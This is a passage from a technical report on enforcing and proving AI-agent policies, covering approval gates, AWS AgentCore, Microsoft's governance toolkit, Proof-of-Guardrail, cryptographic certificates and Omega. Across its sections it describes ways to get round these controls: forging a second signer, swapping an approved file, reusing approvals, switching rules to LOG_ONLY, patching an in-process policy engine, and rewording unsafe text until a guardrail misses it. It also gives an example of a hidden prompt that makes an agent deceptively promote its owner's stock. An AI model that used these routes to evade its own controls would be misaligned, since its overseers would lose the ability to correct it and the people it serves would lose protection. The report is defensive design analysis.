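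NovaFabric's dashboard server denies any request that its developers have not classified, even one from an administrator. It also offers a separate permission, suited to auditors, that lets someone read the audit records but not change anything. These limits apply only to people who go through the server, so an administrator of the machine itself could still edit the "promote_direct" policy, the list of signers or NovaFabric's own code.

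### Who controls the list of signers

The list of trusted signers is an ordinary file on the operator's machine. Seyedkazemi Ardebili writes of this list and the certificates that serve the same purpose elsewhere in NovaFabric that "whoever controls them decides which key counts as which person". If the engineer can edit the file, he can add an imaginary colleague, give her a key and the role of approver, and sign for both. NovaFabric would find two identities and two keys and record the change as properly approved.

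Control of the list therefore gives more power than the right to approve. Under Clark and Wilson's last rule, which fits this case well, whoever decides who may run a program should not be able to run it. At the bookkeeping company, someone who can neither propose nor approve prompts should keep the list, and a second person should confirm each new entry. The company would also need its own record of changes to the list. Seyedkazemi Ardebili says that NovaFabric's audit log records policy decisions, promotions, approvals, legal holds and deletions, but he does not include edits to the list of signers.

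None of this protects the clients from the company, whose managers control the list, the machine and both signers. For that protection, a client would need a say in the approval, for example through a vote among several organisations. The Confidential Consortium Framework, described in a later section, provides such a vote.

### Approving exact content, once

Two real people with valid keys can still produce a bad approval if it doesn't specify what they approved. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions before they reach the computer's operating system. The agent drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a human. If the human doesn't answer in time, the gate refuses the action. A separate program carries out approved actions, and an auditing program reviews the log. Jing concluded that an approval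 must apply to the exact content that will run and must work only once. The system's first versions met neither requirement.

The invoice agent's policy file shows why an approval should refer to the file's content. The engineer submits "policy-12", which adds a new supplier and leaves the approval limit at 1,000 dollars. The finance manager reads it and approves it. Before the file goes live, the engineer replaces it with another file of the same name that sets the limit at 10,000 dollars. If the manager's approval refers only to the name or a ticket number, it now covers a file she has never seen.

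If the approval contains the file's hash, the program that installs the file can recompute the hash and reject a file swapped in after approval. It must hash the same bytes it loads, immediately before loading them, because the file could be swapped after an earlier check. In Jing's system, both the gate and the executing program recompute the hash. The first version hashed only the agent's description of what it intended to do, so a file swapped in after approval still ran. Jing tested seven variants of this swap with a decoy file as the target. Before the repair, two of them deleted the decoy, and afterwards none ran.

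A hash doesn't prevent someone from reusing an approval. Suppose the finance manager approves a limit of 10,000 for one weekend in December to pay large year-end bills, and the old limit returns on Monday. In March the engineer resubmits the same file with the same approval. The hash matches and her signature is valid, so the platform needs a record that the approval has already been used to stop him. An expiry date would also help, but he could still reuse the approval until then.

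Jing's third version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. Making each approval single-use raised that to 100%. The program that carries out the action also marks the approval as used. If a different program were responsible for marking it and crashed before doing so, the approval would remain valid.

NovaFabric meets part of this standard. It ties each approval to one proposal and identifies each version by its hash, but a rollback effectively reuses an old approval.

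Jing found both faults by attacking the working system, after design reviews had missed them. The reuse fault was hard to see even in the results, because a reused approval looked like any other approved action. A company that wants to check its own approvals for these faults should try to swap a file and reuse an approval on a test system, and see whether the software refuses.

In Jing's benchmark, 98.3% of attacks succeeded with no controls and 7.7% with all of them, but the full set of controls also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. The paper is one author's preprint, and the 7.7% relies on a simplified model of the operating system's own restrictions. Those restrictions account for much of the improvement. Jing treats the agent as the adversary and assumes it cannot alter the gate, the policy or the log. An operator can alter all three, so the result doesn't apply to a company that changes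 its own rules.

### Approvals missing from the log

An auditor who checks approvals later, for instance by sampling them, relies on the log being complete. Jing found that entries can be missing even when nobody has tampered with the log. Every action left a full set of entries when one program wrote to the log, but entries disappeared when several programs wrote at the same time.

| Programs writing at once | Entries lost at first | Entries lost after the repair |
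|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

The repair was a lock, which makes each program wait until the previous one has finished writing. With the lock, Jing repeated the test five times at each number of writers and lost nothing, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The original test also left 12 damaged lines in the log, which the software that read it skipped without warning, so the system needed a separate check to count such lines.

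If the log loses the entry for an approval, an honest engineer appears to have changed the prompt without approval. If it loses the entry for the change itself, the auditor does not know to ask about it. A company that tests its log with one agent could miss the problem, because a busy platform has many agents writing to the log.

Chaining the entries by hash doesn't solve this, because a chain reveals changes to logged entries but not the absence of entries that were never written. If two programs read the same last entry and each adds a successor, the chain also splits into two branches, and an auditor can't easily distinguish this accident from tampering. NovaFabric has used a lock to prevent such splits since version 0.107.

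### Agents that approve one another

Companies may want the second approver to be an agent too, since people are slow and find checking dull. Jing cites Microsoft guidance that recommends separate agents where compliance rules require duties to be separated. In finance, for example, one agent would prepare transactions and another would validate them. Jing also cites Kovrr, a cyber-risk company, which objects that separation of duties works among people because nobody can approve their own request, but agents can get round this by sending requests through one another. Jing's experiments don't settle the matter because they leave out agents that collude.

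The objection is strong against a system that only counts names and keys. An operator can give two agents separate identities and keys in a few minutes, and both would pass NovaFabric's comparisons. The second signature adds little if the first agent can start the second agent or write its instructions, or if one engineer wrote both agents' prompts, since he can tell one to propose and the other to agree.

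Even two agents under separate control may make the same mistakes. Let $p$ be the chance that either agent, taken alone, misses a harmful change, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If two agents each miss 10% of harmful changes and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of harmful changes get past both. That share rises to 5.5% if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, and to 10% if the correlation is 1, in which case the second agent adds nothing. Two copies of the same model reading the same summary probably have a correlation closer to 1 than to 0.

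Independence would therefore require more than a second key:

- Different people should control the two agents, and neither agent should be able to start, instruct or reconfigure the other.
- The approving agent should fetch the proposed file itself. If it reads only the proposer's summary, it can't notice what the summary leaves out, and text written to mislead the first agent may reach the second.
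- The agents should use different models, preferably after someone has tested how often both miss the same planted fault.
- The system should prevent two agents from routinely approving each other's requests, for the same reason that NIST suggests rotating human approvers.

NovaFabric's data format can record that one agent started another or delegated work to it. An approval system could use such records to reject an approver that the proposer had started. The promotion check that Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes compares signers' identities but does not test for these relationships.

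A model may also be an unreliable approver when it works alone. Jing instructed three commercial models to require approval before any dangerous action and had each judge 150 cases five times. Together they let through 78.1% of the dangerous operations. That figure overstates the problem for a model acting as a second approver, because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent might confirm its own request. The models' inconsistency is better evidence of unreliability, since the five judgements of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time even at the lowest randomness setting. A proposer that may resubmit a refused change could keep trying until the approver accepts it, so a refusal should also apply to the exact content and stand until a human lifts it.

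A model's approval may be enough for some changes, such as correcting the wording of the agent's emails. For authority settings such as the approval limit, the rule that an assistant must never approve changes to its own authority should extend to any agent it can influence. Human approvers can also make mistakes. Jing notes that an agent may persuade a person to grant it wider access, but did not measure how often this happens.

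## Who can edit the policy on commercial agent platforms

Amazon and Microsoft both supply policy engines for companies that run agents. Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a cloud service operated by Amazon Web Services (AWS), while Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software that customers install and run themselves. The vendors' guides to permissions and limitations don't describe a second approver like the one NovaFabric requires, so one person with the right access may be able to change a policy silently.

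### A tool call through AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore customers write policies in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language, or describe them in ordinary language for the service to convert, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The service stores the policies in a policy engine. The customer attaches the engine to a gateway, through which agents reach their tools. Each gateway can have only one engine.

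Suppose the bookkeeping company runs its invoice agent this way. One policy permits payments in general, and another forbids payments above 1,000 dollars that no employee of the client has confirmed. When an unconfirmed invoice for 9,000 dollars arrives, the tool call goes through these steps:

1. The agent sends the gateway a request to use the payment tool, with the payee and the amount.
2. The gateway passes the request to the policy engine, which compares it with every policy.
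3. The engine decides to refuse. It allows a request only if some policy permits it, and one matching "forbid" policy outweighs any number of permits.
4. The gateway carries out the decision, so the payment tool never runs.

An employee needs the UpdatePolicy permission to change the limit. AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* lists two other required permissions. One determines whether the employee may write policies for particular gateways or for all of them. The other is InvokeGateway, which allows the employee to call the gateway and is needed because the service checks each new policy against the tools the gateway offers.

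The second requirement complicates separation of duties. If the gateway accepts calls from AWS identities, a policy editor may be able to write a rule that gives them access to the payment tool, and then use the tool themselves.

### Enforcing and only logging

AgentCore has a mode called LOG_ONLY, in which the engine evaluates a rule and records the result without acting on it. Companies can use this mode to see how many legitimate requests a new rule would block, but it also lets someone disable a rule without editing its text.

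AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two ways to turn on this mode, each with its own permission. UpdatePolicy can put a single policy into LOG_ONLY while the others remain in force. A change to a single policy takes effect within a few seconds. UpdateGateway can put the whole engine into LOG_ONLY, which stops every policy from blocking anything, whatever its own setting.

The effect of the first switch depends on the policy. If someone puts the "forbid" policy into LOG_ONLY, the agent can pay the 9,000 dollars. If someone puts the "permit" policy into LOG_ONLY, the agent can't pay anyone, because the engine denies any action that no active policy permits.

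The settings are easy to misread. In AWS's example of a policy list, one entry has the status "ACTIVE" and the enforcement mode "LOG_ONLY", so a reader who looks only at the status would think the rule was in force. The engine's mode is set on its connection to the gateway, so every policy can have the mode "ACTIVE" while the gateway enforces none of them. An auditor has to check the gateway's setting as well as each policy's.

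AWS also counts the requests for which a LOG_ONLY policy would have changed the decision, to help customers decide when to start enforcing a rule. An alarm on this count could also reveal that someone had switched the payment limit to LOG_ONLY. The alarm would not detect an edit that raised the limit to 10,000 dollars and left the rule in force.

### A tool call through Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft (2026) released its toolkit in April as a set of packages that developers add to an agent's program. In the simplest setup, three lines of Python load a folder of policy files. When the agent proposes a tool call, the toolkit checks it against these policies and either allows or blocks it. The toolkit can do this inside the agent's own program, without a gateway.

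The policies in Microsoft's toolkit are ordinary files, written in YAML, a plain-text format, or in a policy language such as Cedar. Anyone who can write to those files, or deploy a new copy of the program, can change the rules. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* does not address who should have that access or whether the toolkit records edits to the policies. The toolkit's audit trail shows what agents attempted and whether it was allowed. An auditor would probably need the company's own records of file changes and deployments to find out who changed a rule.

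Enforcement also fails if the program loads no policies, because the toolkit then allows every action. Microsoft gives the example of a developer who adds the toolkit but forgets to load the policy files, after which the dashboard shows the agent as "governed" although no rule applies. AgentCore denies every action when it has no policies, so an engineer who deletes them all stops the invoice agent from paying anyone.

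The toolkit has a strict mode, which refuses any action that no rule allows, and a permissive mode, which allows everything. Microsoft recommends strict mode for production. In both modes, the toolkit refuses a request if an error occurs while the engine is evaluating it. Operators can run a command that lists the loaded policies and flags permissive settings. In May 2026 Microsoft was still working on a warning for programs that start without any policies.

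### Why the engine's location matters

In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose an operating system for agents and object to governance software that runs alongside the agent's code. They single out Microsoft's toolkit, in which the agents and the policy engine share "a single process trust boundary".

A process is a running program together with its memory. The operating system normally prevents one process from writing to another's memory, but it doesn't separate the parts of a single process from each other. In Python, code in one part of a running program can replace a function in another part. A malicious add-on package could therefore replace the engine's check with one that always allows the action, without changing the policy file or its hash.

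This weakness is serious if a developer is dishonest or a package is compromised. It matters less if the threat is the language model, which usually runs elsewhere and only returns text. The model could tamper with the engine only through a tool that runs code inside the agent's process, and could change the rules only through a tool that can write to the policy files.

By May 2026, Microsoft had conceded the main point, describing the toolkit as application-layer middleware, not operating-system or hardware isolation. For production, it recommends adding further layers, such as containers, network policies and access permissions, to catch escape attempts. A container isolates a program from others on the same machine. But if the engine and agent share a process, putting both in one container does not separate them, so the objection remains.

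A better option is to run the engine as a "sidecar", a second container beside the agent's, so that code in the agent's container can't ordinarily overwrite the engine's memory. Microsoft supports this arrangement, and the engine is easy to move because it keeps no state between requests. Code in the agent's container could still bypass the engine and contact the bank directly, so the company also has to block that route or keep the bank credentials out of that container.

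Although AgentCore already keeps its engine outside the agent's code, it has the same problem with direct routes. AWS promises to intercept every action that goes through the gateway, but an agent with its own bank credentials can make payments without it. The company should therefore set up the payment tool to accept requests only from the gateway's identity.

Zou and colleagues also object that such checks inspect a tool's parameters but not what the tool then does on the machine. For example, a tool could start another program with wider powers. They propose tying each approved action to the system calls (requests to the operating system) that the tool makes. The objection also applies to AgentCore, because its engine can check that a request is for $900 but not that the payment tool sends $900. Omega instead runs the policy engine inside a TEE.

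### Separating policy from deployment

Suppose the bookkeeping company uses AgentCore and wants its security team to edit the policy and its developers to deploy the agent. It can't use AWS's sample administrator role, which combines permissions to manage gateways, engines and policies. It also shouldn't give developers BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess, a ready-made set of broad permissions that AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* suggests for using AgentCore.

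The company can write narrower roles because AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock Agentcore* lists the relevant permissions separately. Each permission gives its holder a different way to get the $9,000 payment through.

| Permission | What its holder could do | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| UpdatePolicy | Raise the limit or put the rule into LOG_ONLY | Security team |
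| DeletePolicy | Delete the rule that forbids the payment | Security team |
| UpdateGateway | Put the whole engine into LOG_ONLY | Security team |
| UpdateGatewayTarget | Connect the payment tool's name to a program that pays more than the stated amount | Security team, or developers whose changes it reviews |
| UpdateAgentRuntime, with the right to assign AWS roles | Deploy the agent with a role that can obtain the bank credentials directly | Developers, who may assign only one approved role |

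UpdateGateway is the easiest permission to give to the wrong people, because developers may ask for it to change an unrelated gateway setting. AWS lets customers attach conditions to many permissions, but in May 2026 it listed none for the enforcement mode. The company therefore could not use conditions to let developers update the gateway but not turn off enforcement.

Even if only the security team can edit the policy, any member of the team can still raise the limit alone. AWS recommends keeping policies in version control, and the company could add a maker-checker process to that. Only a deployment program would have the UpdatePolicy permission, and it would install a policy only after two people had approved the exact file.

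An administrator of IAM, AWS's permission system, can undo the whole arrangement. AWS's *Identity and access management for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that IAM administrators control who may use AgentCore's resources. Such an administrator could grant themselves the UpdateGateway permission, switch the engine to LOG_ONLY until the agent had paid the 9,000 dollars, and then reverse both changes.

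The IAM administrator would leave a trace, though. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway event types* lists UpdateGateway among the operations that CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, records along with the identity of whoever made the request. AWS describes the history of the past 90 days as immutable. An auditor who arrives six months later will find no record of the change unless the company has set up a trail, which delivers copies of the log to storage the company chooses. The IAM administrator should not control that storage.

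AWS's list of gateway events does not include UpdatePolicy, the operation that edits a policy. AWS may record these edits elsewhere, so the company should change a test policy and check whether an entry appears.

The bank statement can provide further evidence. In LOG_ONLY, the engine still evaluates each request and logs its decision. If the engine logged a refusal of the 9,000-dollar payment but the bank statement shows that the payment went out, the gateway probably wasn't enforcing the policy at the time. CloudTrail is less useful for this comparison because it records individual tool calls only if the customer enables that, and even then it redacts the contents of the requests.

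AWS could change more than any of the customer's administrators, since it runs the gateway, the policy engine and CloudTrail. It openly reserves the power to change the permissions in its managed policies, such as BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess, which affects every user and role that has those policies attached. AWS says it is most likely to do this when it launches a service or adds operations to an existing one. These changes don't affect roles that use only permissions the customer has written.

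The company has no similar protection against a change to the engine's software. AWS's guides to permissions and policy testing describe no attestation of the engine, so the company has to trust AWS to run it as described. The company's clients have to trust both. AWS has little reason to interfere with one supplier's invoice, so the company's own administrator is the more realistic threat.

The same division is harder to maintain with Microsoft's toolkit, because the developers who deploy the agent's program also choose which policy files it loads and in which mode. To keep the duties separate, the security team would need to control the engine's container and the network rules around it, and whoever administers the underlying servers could still change both. Microsoft has less power over the policy than AWS does, because the core packages run without any cloud service and a new release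 has no effect until the operator installs it. This advantage shrinks if the company runs the toolkit on Microsoft's cloud.

### Signed policies and a separate proxy

With both products, an auditor has to use records of changes to work out which policy applied to a given payment. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a framework called AgentBound that would issue a signed receipt for each action, containing the policy's version number and hash. The agent's owner signs each version of the policy, and nobody can alter it afterwards.

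If somebody raised the invoice agent's limit for a weekend, the receipts for that weekend would contain a different hash, so the auditor would know which payments to examine even if the old policy was restored by Monday. But a payment that bypassed AgentBound would have no receipt at all. Kaul and colleagues assume that the signing keys are safe, that the check always happens before the action, and that the receipts go into an append-only log, but a dishonest operator would try to break these assumptions.

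*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) focuses on preventing agents from bypassing the check. Mandato is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, like AWS's gateway. The tool servers accept connections only from the proxy, and the proxy allows a call only if it fits a signed mandate, which names the permitted tools and limits their parameters. A mandate can also cap the total amount paid over a period, so suppliers could not evade the limit by splitting their bills.

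How much this helps the clients depends on who signs the mandates. If the bookkeeping company signs them, it can sign a higher limit whenever it likes. If each client signs its own, a correctly working proxy would reject a limit the client had not approved, but the company would still run the proxy and could replace it.

Mandato's log chains its entries by hash, and an outside service timestamps it at intervals so that later tampering is detectable. Racioppi acknowledges that an operator could still suppress entries before the next timestamp, and suggests shorter intervals or a second signer. The system is still being built, and Racioppi has published a plan for measuring its performance but no results.

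## Proving that a guardrail ran: Proof-of-Guardrail

AgentBound's receipts and Mandato's log both come from software that the operator runs and could replace. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, propose evidence that the operator can't forge. A TEE signs a statement that a particular public guardrail was running when the agent produced a given response.

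Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, a web page by the company where most of the researchers work, explains the need with an invented example. The "ALICE Finance Copilot" advertises fact-checked, unbiased answers, but its developer, who also operates it, has switched off the fact-checking and added a hidden prompt telling the agent to promote ALICE's own stock, exaggerating if necessary. Users see only confident advice. Publishing the whole agent would expose the deception, but few honest developers would publish theirs, because the prompts are part of what they sell. Proof-of-Guardrail therefore lets a developer prove that the guardrail ran while keeping the rest of the agent private.

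### How one response gets its proof

The guardrail and its settings sit inside a wrapper, a program through which everything entering or leaving the agent has to pass. A proof then takes five steps:

1. The developer publishes the wrapper's source code and loads the wrapper into a TEE. The platform records its measurement, $m$.
2. The developer loads the private agent, including its system prompt, into the running wrapper. This does not change $m$.
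3. A user sends a message, $x$. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail to its inputs, tool calls and outputs, and produces a response, $r$.
4. The wrapper computes a commitment, a hash that ties the proof to these two texts, and asks the platform for an attestation containing $m$ and the commitment:

$$d = \mathrm{Hash}(x, r)$$

5. The user receives the response and the attestation and makes three checks. The signature must lead back to the platform's certificate, $m$ must equal the measurement of the published wrapper, and hashing $x$ and $r$ must give $d$.

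The third check is worthless without the second. The platform signs whatever commitment the program in the TEE supplies, so a developer could get a genuine signature for any text by writing a program that hashes it. The measurement rules this out by showing that the program was the public wrapper, whose code anyone can read to see what it hashes.

Users can make all three checks offline, but they need a reference value for $m$. Sahara AI suggests computing it from an image (the complete software package for the TEE) that is either released by the developer or rebuilt from the source code. A match with the developer's image shows only that the developer is running that image, so somebody still has to confirm that it contains the guardrail. Rebuilding provides better evidence, but it works only if the same source code always produces the same image. AWS points out that, in that case, an independent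 party can verify which code an enclave is running.

The researchers used AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, which reports several measurements. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, PCR0 covers the enclave's image file, PCR1 the operating system's kernel and start-up files, and PCR2 the applications. Sahara AI tells users to compare PCR2, which covers the guardrail. A user who compares only PCR2 could miss a modified kernel, so comparing PCR0 as well would be safer.

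### What the tests found

Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and answer messages on its owner's behalf. OpenClaw ran inside the enclave and could reach its model, GPT-5.1, only through a proxy that applied the guardrail. The guardrail was either Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, or Loki, a program that picks out the claims in a response and checks them by searching the web.

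They also tampered with the system in three ways, and the checks caught every attempt.

| Simulated tampering | Check that failed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a line of the guardrail's code | Measurement | 10 of 10 |
| Changing a random byte of the attestation | Signature | 100 of 100 |
| Changing the response shown to the user | Hash of input and response | 100 of 100 |

These results confirm that the software performs the checks correctly. They are otherwise unsurprising, since hashes and signatures are designed to detect such changes. None of the simulated developers tried to get past the guardrail with a prompt while leaving the code unchanged.

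Running inside the enclave slowed the agent down, mainly because of encryption and the proxies that connect the enclave to the network.

| Task | Ordinary machine | Enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Response to the messages used to test Llama Guard 3 | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Response to the questions used to test Loki | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

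Jin and colleagues report an average added latency of 34%, but that covers only the first two rows. The average across all four is about 30%. Times varied so much between requests that the differences between rows mean little. Creating an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. People chatting with an agent would hardly notice either delay. They would be far more likely to notice Loki, which takes 16 seconds even on an ordinary machine.

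The machine with the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for the ordinary baseline machine, or about $140 a month instead of $8. It needs to be larger because the enclave has to hold the guardrail, its supporting software and a Linux kernel in memory. The bookkeeping company could easily afford the larger machine for its invoice agent, and the increase would be smaller if the agent already needed more than the tiny baseline machine.

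### What a valid proof leaves open

Because the platform measures only the wrapper, the developer can rewrite the agent's prompt between two responses and both proofs will be valid. ALICE's developer could turn on fact-checking but keep the instruction to promote the stock. Loki might then stop the invented forecasts, but an answer that mentioned only the true facts in ALICE's favour would pass. The bookkeeping company could tell its agent to accept every invoice from one supplier. A guardrail that screens invoices for hidden instructions would not flag this, and $m$ would not change. Omega, covered in the next section, attests the agent as well.

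A malicious agent might also attack the wrapper from inside. In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, a small server in the enclave accepts a text and obtains an attestation for it. An agent that could run its own commands in the enclave might send this server a text that the guardrail never saw. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only prompts and other material that can't run as code. In *ClawGuard*, Jin describes the released software as a research prototype and says its assurance assumes nobody can run arbitrary commands inside the enclave.

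Each proof covers a single response. The wrapper creates a new attestation for every input, and an earlier attestation is not evidence of what is running now. A developer could keep a guarded copy of the agent for users who ask for proof and an unguarded copy for everyone else. A client of the bookkeeping company would therefore need a proof for every payment, and the bank would have to refuse payments that lacked one.

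The Telegram demonstration also leaves the user's message $x$ out of its commitment, which is only $\mathrm{Hash}(r)$. Someone could take a proven response such as "Yes, that is a sensible plan" and present it as the answer to a different question. Including $x$ prevents this and lets users guard against replay by putting a random number in their question. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* shows that the attestation format already has an optional field for such a number and records when the platform created the document.

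The guardrail can run exactly as published and still make mistakes. On unsafe content, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 0.59, meaning that 59% of the messages it flagged really were unsafe, and a recall of 0.54, meaning that it flagged 54% of the unsafe messages. The F1 score combines the two and is 1 for a perfect classifier:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.59 \times 0.54}{0.59 + 0.54} \approx 0.56$$

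For every 100 unsafe messages, the guardrail catches 54 and misses 46, and it also wrongly flags about 38 safe messages. Loki did better at finding false statements, with a recall of 0.81, but it also labeled 39% of true statements as false.

A dishonest developer can also search for such mistakes. The guardrail's code is public, so the developer can test wordings on a private copy until one gets through. If each rewording of an unsafe message had an independent 46% chance of passing, at least one of three would pass about 84% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore say that nobody should advertise the system as proof of safety. They hope researchers will agree on which guardrails are good enough to require. That depends partly on testing, and a later section covers safety tests that a TEE attests.

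In these experiments, Llama Guard 3 ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent each text to OpenRouter, which provides access to many models, and acted on the reply. The attestation shows that the wrapper made this request, but not that OpenRouter ran the genuine Llama Guard 3. OpenRouter could therefore substitute another model, the problem that Cai and colleagues studied. The wrapper can use certificate pinning, accepting only a known certificate from the service, to confirm that it has reached OpenRouter, but users still have to decide whether to trust OpenRouter.

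They also have to trust AWS. The Nitro Hypervisor, the software that divides AWS's physical machines into virtual ones, measures the enclave and issues the attestation, and the signature leads back to AWS's certificate authority. Jin and colleagues accept this because the developer already relies on AWS for hosting. The attestation is a real improvement for the bookkeeping company's clients, since the company can't forge AWS's signature. It would be much weaker evidence about a service that AWS runs itself, such as AgentCore's policy engine.

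### Proof without trusted hardware

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, June 2026) proposes a way to remove the need to trust AWS or any chip. The agent would attach to each action a mathematical proof that the action satisfies a formal policy. The recipient would check the proof and refuse the action if the proof failed.

The method turns a policy into an expression that equals zero when an action complies and is positive when it doesn't. Take the rules that the invoice agent must pay the amount on the invoice and that an employee of the client must confirm anything above 1,000 dollars. Let $a$ be the payment and $v$ the amount on the invoice. Let $c$ be 1 if the employee has confirmed the payment and 0 otherwise, and let $L(a)$ be 0 for payments up to 1,000 and 1 for larger ones. In Gabbay's scheme the policy becomes

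$$E = (a - v)^2 + L(a)\,(c - 1)^2.$$

The first term is zero only if the payment matches the invoice. The second is zero if the payment is within the limit or the employee has confirmed it, because a product is zero whenever one of its factors is. Neither term can be negative, so their sum, $E$, is zero only if both rules hold. For an unconfirmed payment of 9,000 dollars on a matching invoice, $E$ is 1 and the bank refuses. If the employee confirms the payment, $E$ becomes 0. For a payment of 900 dollars on an invoice for 950, $E$ is 2,500.

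The bank could calculate $E$ itself if it had all the data. The cryptography is for cases in which the data are private or the calculation is long. A compiler would translate the policy $\phi$ into a relation $R$, and the agent would prove the statement

$$\exists w.\; R_{\phi,\mathrm{action}}(\mathrm{pub}, w) = 0,$$

which means that some private data $w$, such as the contents of the invoice, satisfy the policy together with the public data. The bank would receive a certificate containing the proof, the action, the public data, an identifier for the policy and details of how to verify the proof. It would not have to rerun the agent's work, and in a zero-knowledge version, which reveals nothing except that the statement is true, it would not see the invoice either.

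A developer could then change the agent's prompt at will, since a payment that broke the policy would have no valid certificate. But if the bank accepted any policy identifier the bookkeeping company sent, the company could switch to a policy with a limit of 10,000 and prove compliance with that. The bank therefore needs to know which policy the client agreed to, just as a verifier of attestations needs a reference value. Gabbay states that a certificate can't show that the policy is the right one or that the compiler is free of errors.

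Gabbay has not yet demonstrated the scheme on an agent. Gabbay's *Arithmetisation of computation via polynomial semantics for first-order logic* had already proposed a proof-of-concept way to verify such expressions. The June paper explains the translation and works through small examples, such as a table of each step in calculating 2² = 4, but reports no proving times. The compiler, the benchmarks, and methods for auditing policies and recording their versions are still to come.

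Measurements from a related system suggest that proving compliance with simple limits would take little time and space. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built software with which a trading agent proves that a client's order is within a limit of 10 million dollars without revealing the amount. Creating a proof took 6.2 milliseconds, checking it took 1.0 millisecond, and the proof occupied 608 bytes. However, the proof covers only the number the agent supplied, which may not match the real order. Gopalakrishna proposes having an attested program in a TEE read the number from the original record, which again requires trusted hardware. He has tested this only with a simulated attestation service.

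Proving that a request complies with a policy also does not show that the system then carried out the same request, as Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) point out in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*. They suggest closing this gap with attestation, a TEE or verifiable receipts of what the system executed. For the invoice agent, the bank could largely close it by paying the exact amount in the certificate to the payee named there.

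Many guardrails apply rules that have no such formula, such as judging whether an invoice looks forged. A mathematical proof could in principle show that the guardrail's model ran correctly, whatever its verdict, but producing one is still slow. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) reports about 120 seconds per proof for a model with 7 billion parameters, and Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes for one with 13 billion. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, and the enclave produced its attestations in a tenth of a second.

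## Attesting an agent together with its policy: Omega

Under Proof-of-Guardrail, the platform measures only the wrapper around the agent, so the operator can rewrite the agent's prompt. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) proposes Omega, a system that also measures the agent, its model and its policy. The paper assumes an adversary who controls the cloud, including the network, the disks and the software that hosts the virtual machines.

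Omega therefore runs in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that contains a whole virtual machine instead of a single program. It uses AMD's SEV-SNP for this. Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), so Omega also needs a GPU with similar protection and uses Nvidia's H100. Before using the GPU, Omega checks the GPU's attestation and sets up an encrypted connection to it.

### Three privilege levels in one virtual machine

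A confidential virtual machine keeps the host out, but by default it doesn't separate the programs inside it from one another. A hijacked agent might therefore tamper with the policy engine, much as Zou and colleagues feared with Microsoft's toolkit. Giving every agent its own virtual machine would prevent this, but each one takes about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's technology allows only about 500 per server.

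Omega instead puts many agents in one virtual machine and divides it into privilege levels, which the processor enforces. A lower number means more power:

- Level 0 holds the monitor, a small program that sets the permissions of the other levels and keeps the measurements.
- Level 1 holds the policy engine. It is part of the orchestrator, which starts the agents and passes on their messages. The code that handles storage and the GPU also runs here.
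- Level 2 holds the agents and the service that runs the language model.

An agent at level 2 can't read or change the memory of the two levels above it. It also has no network connection, so it can reach a tool only through level 1, which checks with the policy engine first. Omega's agents therefore start with no direct route to the bank, whereas AgentCore's customers have to block such routes themselves.

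### One measurement of the platform, then one for each run

Measuring everything before each answer would be slow, since a model's file can be very large. Omega therefore measures the parts that stay the same only once:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware measures the monitor. Omega then measures each further component as it loads, and continues only if the result matches a value built into the monitor.
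2. The user sends a random number. Omega returns a report signed by AMD's hardware that covers this number, the GPU's attestation and a public key. If the report is in order, the user and Omega agree on a key for encrypting later requests.
3. The user sends a request, a policy of their own and a new random number. If nobody has run this application before, Omega fetches the agents' code, the model, any adapters (small sets of extra weights that tailor a model to a task) and the agent policy from an external registry. The agent policy is the one that the agents' provider wrote. Omega hashes each item and keeps the hashes in protected memory.
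4. Omega runs the agents and then hashes the input, the user policy and the result. It returns the result with a report that combines these hashes with the stored ones and the random number.

Measuring and attesting took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model, 1.6 seconds for the agent, and about 0.2 seconds for the input and result. The whole process therefore takes about 26 seconds on the first run, but only about 0.2 seconds on later runs that reuse the stored measurements. Omega's measurements include the prompt, so ALICE's developer could not add an instruction to promote the company's stock without changing a hash.

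### Two agents and a two-line policy

Bodea and colleagues give the example of a financial application with two agents. A coordinator receives the user's request and fetches market data, and an analyst interprets the data. Slightly simplified, the coordinator's policy is:

```
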